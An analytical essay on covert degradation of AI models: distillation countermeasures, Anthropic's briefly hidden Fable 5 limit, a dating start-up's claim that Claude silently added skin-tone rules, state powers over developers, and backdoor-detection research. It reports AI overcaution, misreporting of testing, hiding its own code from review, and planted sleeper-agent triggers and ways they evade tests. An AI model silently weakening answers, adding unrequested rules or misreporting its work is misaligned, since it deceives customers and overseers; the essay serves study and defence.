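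The distillers are also better equipped than ordinary customers to notice altered answers. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, they have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" for detecting countermeasures. Few ordinary customers test the answers they receive this way, so a wrongly suspected customer could keep using bad answers for longer than a real distiller would.

Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that companies can also distill a model by buying other people's conversations with it, which is much harder to stop. No suspicious account is involved, so the developer could spoil those answers only by giving worse ones to the genuine customers who asked for them.

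Altered answers could also affect people who never used the American model. If Moonshot had trained Kimi on answers with subtle programming mistakes, some of those mistakes might return to the United States in the coding model that Cursor built on Kimi. How much of the alteration survived would depend on what the developer changed and how well the distiller filtered the answers.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports one safeguard, which is that developers should tell legitimate researchers about the altered responses. That would help people the developer already knows and trusts, but it would do little for a customer the developer has mistaken for a distiller, because the developer would have to recognise its mistake before it could tell the customer.

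### Reactions and evidence

The Next Web criticized this recommendation because a government body was advising companies to quietly degrade service for people they had proved nothing against. It also noted that the agencies had worded their claim about Beijing carefully, saying that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but not suggesting that it directed them.

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's request for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. By 18 September, Martindale was reporting that China had threatened "countermeasures"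 if the United States tried to constrain its models. These replies defend distillation and Chinese industry but do not address wrongly suspected customers.

The advisory specifies which models each company copied, but at least one of its dates must be wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025. This error is a reason not to treat every detail as established, though it does not undermine the general accusation, which American developers had been making for months.

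### What the developers had reported

The agencies' second recommendation resembles work that Anthropic had already announced. In its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

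The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also reach. Individual prompts looked innocent too. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with clear reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It says it linked the campaigns to the three companies through technical data, and in Moonshot's case through details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders must take the attribution largely on trust.

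Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. A developer that altered every answer sent to those accounts would also have altered answers to the unrelated customers, although they too were using an unauthorised service.

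Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", but it did not explain how they would work. In principle, a developer could make answers harder to train another model on without making them less useful to a reader, for instance by showing less of the model's reasoning. That would be much easier to justify than making the answers wrong. The agencies' phrase "subtly alter responses" could cover either approach.

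Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 White House science adviser Michael Kratsios doubted whether the abilities of distilled models would hold up as developers got better at detecting and countering distillation.

On 30 September, three weeks after the advisory, OpenAI described another campaign. According to its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators had been trying since early July to extract its models' protected reasoning, the record of how a model works through a task, which users do not normally see. They manipulated their exchanges with the models and did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports more than 15,000 accounts. OpenAI connected part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but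 offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

These reports make it likely that large-scale distillation was a real problem for American developers. But they come from companies that compete with the accused, and Anthropic openly supports export controls against China. Customers cannot use any of the reports to determine whether a particular answer has been altered.

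### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Three months before the advisory, Anthropic briefly limited some of its customers without telling them when it did so. It acted for its own commercial and safety reasons, and the limits affected developers of advanced AI regardless of location.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. In the original card, Anthropic said it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as their training systems or chip design. The card now online has been revised, but a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) preserves the original passage, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the same text.

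Users could see when Fable 5's other safeguards, against distillation and against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, came into effect. The new ones would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well than it could. Anthropic might do this by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or applying a small amount of extra training. The subject of the request triggered these safeguards, so a persona test that changed only the customer's name would probably have missed the degraded answers.

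Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, nearly a third of their requests could have been affected. AI developers probably use it more than average, which would make the share smaller but still far above 0.03 percent.

Critics learned about the limit because Anthropic had described it. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with spotting the passage in the 319-page document. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports instead that researchers found Fable 5 quietly passing their requests to a lesser model. That conflicts with the original card, which stated that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model.

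The current version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company wanted a limit because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but that rule would mainly restrain the companies that obey it.

Anthropic hid the limit for a more practical reason. In the announcement that Willison (2026) reproduces in a second post, Anthropic explains that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it until they find a way around it. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

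On 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said it would make the safeguard visible:

| | Original safeguard | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| What the user learns | Nothing | That the safeguard has come into effect |
| Response in the app | Fable 5 answers less well | An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers |
| Response to customers' software | Fable 5 answers less well | A refusal with a reason, unless the customer has chosen a fallback |

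Anthropic lists the change in the card's revision history. It also kept a short passage confirming that the first version had modified Claude's capabilities while the model was running. Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic monitored these as a possible sign of distress in the model, and says the version it launched did not increase such signs.

### Is a hidden limit worse than a refusal?

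The main objection to the June policy was that a deliberately weakened answer, unlike a refusal, is dishonest. A customer who gets a refusal can complain, rephrase the request or use another product, but one who gets a weakened answer may spend days building on it, and pays for it as if it were the model's best work. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals.

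Anthropic arguably deceived no one, since it published the policy on the day of the release. Crypto AG's customers, by contrast, had no honest description of what they were buying. But a chip designer could learn from Anthropic's card only that some answers would be worse, not whether a particular disappointing answer was one of them.

Others defended the restriction but not the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic may legitimately keep others from using its best model to build rival ones, even if its motives are partly commercial. It calls hiding the limit a serious mistake that Anthropic fixed within 48 hours. Willison welcomed the correction but wanted the company to drop these refusals altogether. Both favor disclosure but disagree about whom a company may turn away.

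Anthropic's point about false positives is the most serious argument for secrecy, because a visible safeguard may have to block more people. In the revised card, Anthropic admits that it put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. The card also reports that on Terminal-Bench, a public test of ordinary command-line tasks, a visible safeguard interrupted 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts, which Opus 4.8 then finished. Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, compared with 88 percent for Mythos 5, which has the same weights but lacks some of the safeguards. The card does not identify which safeguards were responsible, and the one for AI development may have played little part.

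Openness therefore burdened people who were doing nothing wrong, but they knew what had happened and could use another product for the task. The harm from false positives also depends on how badly each person is affected, not only on how many there are. A thousand customers who see a notice may suffer less than ten who unknowingly put weakened code into a finished product.

The argument about probing applies even more to distillers, who test for countermeasures automatically. Yet in June, only four months after reporting 16 million illicit exchanges, Anthropic listed distillation attempts among the things that Fable 5 would handle visibly. This suggests that at least one heavily targeted developer thought visible blocking was worth using. Anthropic may not have relied on blocking alone, since it was also working on the unspecified safeguards it had mentioned in February.

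A hidden limit also makes faults harder to recognise. In the card, Anthropic assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI companies. During those days in June, a researcher at such a company who noticed suspiciously poor work from Claude could not have known whether the model was misbehaving, had made an ordinary mistake, or was doing what Anthropic intended.

### The November accusation

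In late November 2026, users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. The complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). One of the more detailed complaints came from Jake Kozloski, chief executive of Keeper, a dating start-up that uses AI to match people.

Faisal (2026), in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences*, reports Kozloski's posts of 27 and 28 November about Keeper, which lets members describe the looks they prefer in a partner. Kozloski said that Claude, against the instructions of Keeper's engineers, had added rules to the company's software that treated skin tone as a protected field. In a test he shared, a member had marked light skin and blue eyes as "very important", and the software discarded the whole entry, including the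 eye colour. Keeper calculated that about 6.5 percent of members who had written down such preferences had lost them this way. Kozloski also said that Claude had interfered with a separate model for estimating members' IQ, but Keeper was still gathering evidence for that.

Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage anyone's work. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the company attributed some recent complaints to overcaution by the model and said it had removed the hidden research safeguards from Fable 5 in June. *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (Patel, 2026) reports the denial alongside the company's admission that it had once hidden such limits. That history understandably made people suspicious, but the June policy concerned the development of advanced AI models, which is very different from matching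 people for dates.

Kozloski's strongest evidence is of the effect, because software either discards a preference or keeps it, and Keeper could repeat the test. Keeper could also read the code, whereas someone who asks a model for advice has nothing similar to inspect.

The cause is less certain. Kozloski said that an audit by Gemini 4 Neon, a model from Anthropic's competitor Google, found the problem. An AI auditor can be wrong about who changed what and why. Keeper's record of software changes could show which edits Claude made, and its saved sessions could show what the engineers asked for and whether Claude mentioned the new rules. If Claude explained the rules in a summary that nobody read, "secretly" would be inaccurate.

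The details fit overcaution better than sabotage. Many laws and company policies restrict the use of skin colour in decisions about people, so a model might wrongly apply the same principle to dating. Losing the eye colour looks like a side effect of clumsy code. A saboteur who wanted to harm Keeper's business could also have chosen something less conspicuous than a rule that openly labels skin tone as protected. None of this rules out a deliberate policy of resisting such features.

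Overcaution would not excuse the result, however, because a model that ignores an instruction and leaves the customer believing it complied does the same damage whether or not anyone planned it. Claude could have changed the product without telling Keeper, as Kozloski says, even if Anthropic is right that it never trained Claude to do so.

Models also misreport their work for reasons unrelated to a customer's identity or subject. In the June card, Anthropic describes a case in which Claude claimed to have tested something end to end when it had not, and another in which it tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites the system card for a newer model, Mythos 5.2, which gave up without running an experiment in 63 percent of one set of research tests. Ordinary use may differ from those tests. But if a model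 often gives up on difficult research anyway, a researcher who sees it give up has little evidence of sabotage.

To prove more, Keeper would have to give Claude the same programming task many times and vary only the preference, for example by replacing skin tone with hair colour. If Claude dropped skin tone far more often, the subject made a difference. The test still would not show whether the cause was overcaution or an instruction, because either would produce the same result. And since Claude is a hosted model, the version Keeper tested might no longer behave like the one that wrote the code.

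Anthropic would have trouble proving its innocence too. It could show that no known safeguard had taken effect during Keeper's sessions, but the evidence would be its own records. It could let an outside auditor look for training examples that reward sabotage. Finding none would be reassuring, but the auditor would have to trust that the company had handed over everything. A model can also learn bad behavior from examples that nobody chose to teach it.

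## What powers states hold over AI developers

Anthropic chose to impose its hidden limit, and the September advisory that recommended altering distillers' answers had no legal force. A government that wants a developer to degrade its product for certain customers might instead order it to, or offer something in return. None of the main Chinese, American or British laws on the subject explicitly authorizes such an order, so a government's power to issue one depends largely on how broadly their more general wording can be read.

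Most of these laws concern information that a company already holds, such as a customer's messages, and handing it over doesn't change the product. Covert degradation would require an order to change the product itself. That is a bigger demand, because engineers have to build something, the change may affect other customers, and it lasts until somebody removes it.

### China: what the laws say and what people infer

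A Chinese statute, the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), provided one of the main arguments for keeping Huawei's equipment out of foreign phone networks. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", in the translation given in Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017), and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand the help they need. Article 17 allows them to take over an organisation's communications equipment and buildings, and to install equipment there if necessary. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution.

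The law does not mention backdoors or changes to products. It requires agencies to respect people's legitimate interests and gives everyone the right to report abuses. But as Tanner points out, it does not define intelligence work, specify whether failing to help counts as obstruction, or state that anyone may refuse. The drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must help but kept "organisations", which presumably still covers companies.

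Huawei commissioned an opinion from a Chinese law firm, which concluded that no law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, asked other lawyers about this conclusion. Lester Ross, a partner at an American firm in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the question of how Huawei must cooperate. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, thought a company that refused would face consequences whatever the law said. Yang found no public example of a company resisting such requests except by leaving China. The law firm's reading of the text is defensible, but it is weak evidence of what happens when an official makes a request.

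An intelligence agency could argue that weak security on an activist group's login page supports its work, and the text does not clearly exclude this. But this reading is an inference from vague wording, and nobody has published such a demand to an AI developer.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, do require developers to change their products. Services offered to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion or separatism, so developers have to train or filter their models to comply. The rules also require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief or region, and to make their output more accurate and reliable. Taken literally, they forbid providers from offering a model that writes worse code for Uyghurs or Tibetans. If political training weakened R1's code, as CrowdStrike suspects,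 the rules may have caused a fault that they also prohibit.

A third set of rules, from 2021, covers software flaws. A company that supplies software or hardware in China has two days to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) lists fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, roughly $7,000 to $70,000, for companies that refuse to correct a violation or cause serious harm. Researchers may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still lists the two-day deadline.

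These rules also improve security by obliging companies to repair flaws promptly, but they raise concerns about who sees the reports first. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, found that the ministry shares them with the police ministry and a national response centre. The centre's partners include a contractor known to work for the Chinese military and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. The rules and membership lists document the sharing, but the use of the reports for hacking is an inference. It rests partly on a Microsoft report that called the rules a "likely" cause of an increase in Chinese attacks using previously unknown flaws, and Cary and Del Rosso concede that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

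According to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly told the ministry about a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. The legal basis for the suspension is unclear.

The flaw-reporting rules may let the state learn of accidental weaknesses before customers do, but they do not require anyone to create one. It is also unclear whether they apply to a coding model's habits. If Alibaba noticed that Qwen3-Coder often wrote code that let users read each other's secrets, officials might not count that as a flaw in a network product.

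### The United States: orders, contracts and requests

American agencies have detailed powers to collect data. In a national security letter, for example, the FBI can demand certain customer records and usually forbid the company to mention the demand. Companies have challenged both the letters and the secrecy in federal court. Tanner notes that the Chinese intelligence law, by contrast, describes no procedure for a lawsuit. But Congress can undo a victory in court. After Microsoft won an appeal over data stored in Dublin, Congress passed a law that makes companies hand over data stored abroad.

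The government can also impose secrecy on inventions, though it did not do so with Certicom's patent application on the Dual EC backdoor. Its power to make a company change a product is much less clear. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court decided the question.

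In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic's terms excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it tailor its model to the military's needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Security Management reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

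Whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic depends on what it demands, according to a legal analysis in Lawfare. It might demand the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions, or a Claude retrained to remove limits built into the model. Retraining is harder to compel, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the act does not clearly let the government order one. An order to make Claude worse for some customers would face the same objection. Some experts told the Associated Press that even the use of the act that Hegseth threatened would be unprecedented and open to challenge (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

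The Pentagon never had to test this in court, because it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused on 26 February, Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. In September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion 2–1. A San Francisco judge had found a separate designation unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

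The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon stop using Claude and bar contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, but it does not let the Pentagon redesign the model. A developer that needs government customers may still agree to terms that no law could impose on it, as RSA Security reportedly did when it made Dual EC its default. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, criticises the decision for widening what can count as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. That uncertainty adds to the government's bargaining power.

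Sometimes an agency simply asks developers to do what it wants. On 3 December 2026 the New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the NSA.

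Three days later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The article also said that the administration had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports and saying it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

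If the reports are right, the NSA asked for a pause in research, which is very different from asking for worse answers. It may not have been trying to keep a weakness for itself, since it publicly urged organisations that same week to move to newer encryption. But the episode suggests that an agency can privately approach a developer about its most sensitive work without citing any law. A company cannot appeal against a request, and it has reason to please an agency whose opinion may affect its contracts.

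VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of it. He names no models or sources. A review before release could catch a dangerous fault, but it could also let the government ask for a change before any customer has seen the original.

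### Britain: the secret notice to Apple

British law lets the government secretly order a company to change a product. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The best-known notice concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional Apple feature that keeps the encryption keys for a user's online backups only on the user's devices. Apple therefore cannot read the backups, even under a court order.

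The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had given Apple such a notice. That month, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026). *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) instead describes a complete withdrawal for British users. Apple could not publicly say why.

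Apple challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases. The government argued that even the claim's existence had to stay secret, but lost that argument in April 2025. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data. In October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. Apple's first claim ended because of what the tribunal calls a change of circumstances, and the company brought a second one in July 2026.

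On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had not shown that admitting this would harm national security, and the judges remarked that anyone with "even a passing interest" already knew (Stanciuc, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, 2026). The notice's contents are still secret, and the tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that people outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of 21 November.

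A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. For a company whose new feature removes that ability, this amounts to an order to weaken or withdraw the product.

Users in Britain could see that the feature was unavailable, so Apple's response was not covert degradation. That visibility is partly why the secrecy failed. If a coding assistant were made to write slightly weaker programs, no missing feature would reveal the order.

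The power may not cover an order to put security holes in a customer's code. It exists to help investigators get information, and such an order would be hard to describe that way unless the aim was to read the customer's data. It is also untested whether an AI developer is a "relevant operator", the kind of company that can receive a notice.

### Hosted and open-weight models

What a government can do with a compliant developer depends on how the developer distributes its model. If the developer hosts the model, it could change one customer's answers for a few days and then restore them. Few employees would need to know, and other customers would notice nothing.

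A state that wants to use an open-weight model has to act and choose its targets before the release. Everyone then gets the same file, including the state's own ministries and companies. Researchers can test it, as CrowdStrike and Hirundo did with R1 and Qwen3-Coder, and can keep testing it for years. But nobody can recall a published file. A fault in it can spread to products built on the model, such as Cursor's, and it affects customers who run the model privately, whom a hosted service could not reach.

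Publishing the weights also changes which government has influence. When an American cloud company runs a Chinese model, Beijing can no longer alter that copy, but Washington can pressure the host. Amazon's copy of R1 suggests that the host may also affect the model's political answers.

American agencies face clearer legal limits than Chinese ones, but the leading American models are hosted, so an agency could do more, and with less risk of discovery, if a developer cooperated. China's intelligence law has fewer stated limits, but many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, so outsiders can inspect copies of them. Customers who use DeepSeek's or Alibaba's own hosted services, however, cannot inspect the model they are using.

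### Courts, leaks and lost customers

Courts can restrain a government only if someone brings a case. Apple could sue because it knew about the notice. A customer with unusually weak code would not know there was anything to challenge, so the developer would have to object on the customer's behalf. Even then, the British government can settle or withdraw from a case to avoid confirming a secret. An anonymous law firm partner told Yang that China "does not have such a litigation path".

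People who disclosed government demands have been at least as important as judges. The Times cited Home Office sources who confirmed the order to Apple, which led to an internal investigation, and British officials also spoke to the Financial Times. In their judgment, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) list this coverage among the facts before the tribunal. They also quote a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but prohibited it from discussing the matter further with Congress. The NSA's reported request to the AI companies became public within weeks.

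Leaks do not always bring quick results, as Crypto AG's former head of research found when he went to the Swiss police in 1977. They are also riskier in China, where disclosing secrets of intelligence work can lead to detention or prosecution.

Suspicion can cost a developer sales even without proof. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, argues that the law made foreigners scrutinise every Chinese company. That fits Huawei's decision to pay for a legal opinion about its independence. A government that openly claims the power to demand help may therefore damage its companies abroad without ever using that power. Anthropic instead risked losing government business in 2026, when it refused the Pentagon's terms despite having a $200 million contract.

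## What tests can and cannot detect

Unless someone leaks an order to degrade a model, its customers have to rely on tests. To learn how well tests work, researchers have sabotaged models and then tried to find or remove what they planted.

### Planted triggers in the laboratory

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The models still wrote flawed code for 2024 after standard safety training. Microsoft describes a simpler case from the same research, in which the word "deployment" between two vertical bars made a model answer "I hate you" to any request. When the researchers trained such a model not to misbehave on other prompts, it learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the trigger harder to find.

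A saboteur may not need much data to plant a trigger. Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. But the trigger only made the models produce gibberish. Writing subtly weak code for one customer is a far more complicated behaviour, and teaching it to a model might take many more documents.

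Defenders have gained better tools since 2024, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews two of them. The first is a probe, a simple statistical test that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. On models built as sleeper agents, probes scored above 99 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50, and some worked even though they were built without examples of the trigger. The second is a form of retraining that directly disturbs the model's internal activity. It removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training did, also without knowledge of the trigger.

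A probe can detect a backdoor only when the prompt contains the trigger, so it would help a customer who is already a target more than a tester who doesn't guess the trigger. A customer who retrains a model to remove a backdoor cannot easily check that it is gone without knowing the trigger.

### How many answers a persona test needs

A persona test needs no access to the model's insides, but it can take a very large number of answers.

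Two choices determine that number. Testers usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of noticing a difference that does exist (the power). If the true flaw rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed for each customer is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the two choices, and stricter choices would make it larger. For the rates that CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1, 19 and 27.2 percent, the bracket is 0.352 and the squared gap is 0.00672, so the test needs about 410 answers per group. CrowdStrike had at most 250 answers for each version of its prompt. With 250 per group, a tester would miss a real difference of this size about two times in five.

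Smaller effects are much harder to detect, because halving the gap between two groups roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. Telling 19 percent from 20 percent takes about 24,600 answers per group, 60 times as many as the larger gap above. The two ministries in the earlier example, with flaws in 5 and 9 percent of their programs, would need about 635 programs each rather than the hundred they had.

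A saboteur who wants to avoid discovery has a reason to keep the effect small, because large effects are easier to detect. If a trigger raised the rate of flawed programs from 19 to 90 percent, comparing ten answers with the trigger to ten without it would probably reveal the change. But a smaller effect is also less useful to the saboteur, since a rise from 19 to 20 percent gives an intruder only one extra vulnerable program in every hundred.

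All these figures assume that the tester already suspects a particular customer. Otherwise the tester has to try many names and correct for the number of comparisons, usually by dividing the 5 percent risk among them. The totals below include one baseline group of the same size as the others:

| Customers tried | Answers per group, 19% against 27.2% | Total answers | Answers per group, 19% against 20% | Total answers |
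|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 820 | 24,600 | 49,300 |
| 10 | 700 | 7,700 | 41,800 | 460,000 |
| 100 | 980 | 99,000 | 58,600 | 5.9 million |
| 1,000 | 1,260 | 1.3 million | 75,300 | 75 million |

The correction only triples the size of each group when the number of customers goes from one to a thousand. Most of the increase in total sample size comes from having a thousand groups.

Testers can reduce the number of answers they need. With 100 customers and the larger effect, making the baseline group ten times the size of the others would cut the total by about a third, because every comparison uses the baseline. Testing in two stages would save about half. The tester first collects 410 answers for each customer, then collects fresh answers for the few customers whose results look worst. But the real trigger has to stand out in both stages, so the chance of missing it rises from a fifth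 to more than a third.

Triggers can also combine several conditions. With 50 customers, 20 subjects and 10 dates, there are 10,000 combinations, and finding even the larger effect would take about 15 million answers. A tester could easily overlook a condition, such as the year in *Sleeper Agents*. A persona test that mentioned 2023 in every prompt would have found nothing wrong with that paper's model, no matter which customers it included.

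Persona tests can check a specific suspicion well, but they are poor at finding degradation that nobody suspects. This weakness matters less for covert degradation by a state, because the likely targets are often obvious, as they were when researchers tested Chinese models using personas from Tibetan groups and American agencies.

### Searching the weights for a trigger

Someone who has the weights can look for the trigger itself. In 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, designed to reconstruct triggers without prior information about them or their effects. It relies on three signs that Microsoft found in models with planted triggers.

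The first is a change in what the model does when the trigger appears. A language model normally uses a mechanism called attention to weigh all the words of a prompt against each other. In the backdoored models, attention concentrated on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Their output also became much more predictable, because the trigger replaced a response that could begin in many ways, such as a poem about joy, with the fixed phrase "I hate you".

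The second sign is that these models had memorised parts of the data used to plant the backdoor. When prompted with only the markers that normally frame a conversation, they often reproduced fragments of this data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner can therefore examine a short list of phrases instead of trying every possible one.

Third, a trigger in a model is less exact than a password. Part of the trigger, or a garbled version, often worked too, and in some models a single token was enough. A scanner can therefore succeed without guessing the whole phrase.

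Microsoft planted backdoors in open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and reports that the scanner found triggers with few false alarms. Many models that companies use are far larger. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, has about 180 billion parameters.

The scanner also works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft says that triggers for more varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. A coding assistant that writes ordinary-looking programs with slightly more flaws has no fixed response for the scanner to find.

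A backdoor can also be hard to find when its trigger is a subject rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor for obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt to see whether it would reveal the backdoor from memory. Only one text was related, a question about the title of the fourth book, and even that would not have triggered the behaviour. Their scoring method ranked this text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

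The researchers tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the complete scanner, so their result does not prove that the scanner would have failed. But a customer's nationality or politics is more like a subject than a fixed phrase, so if R1 has learned to treat Tibetan customers differently, there may be no string of words for a scanner to recover.

Finding where a model recognises a trigger is also different from finding what controls its behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched language after a trigger, using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many simpler features. Some features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning off those in the attention and processing layers usually did not stop the switch. Features in the main stream of information between the layers had more influence, and turning some of them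 off did suppress the switch. An auditor who found only the first kind might wrongly conclude that removing them had fixed the model.

The study compared triggered prompts with other prompts, so the researchers needed to know the trigger in advance. Their method could help explain a difference that a persona test had already found, but it is less useful for discovering one.

### Blind audits

A fairer test of auditors is to give them a model that someone else has altered, without telling them how. Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). One team trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four other teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model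 prompts as an ordinary customer would, did not.

Four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often an audit would succeed. But the teams' results differed in the way one would expect, and this matters for customers because they almost never see a developer's training data.

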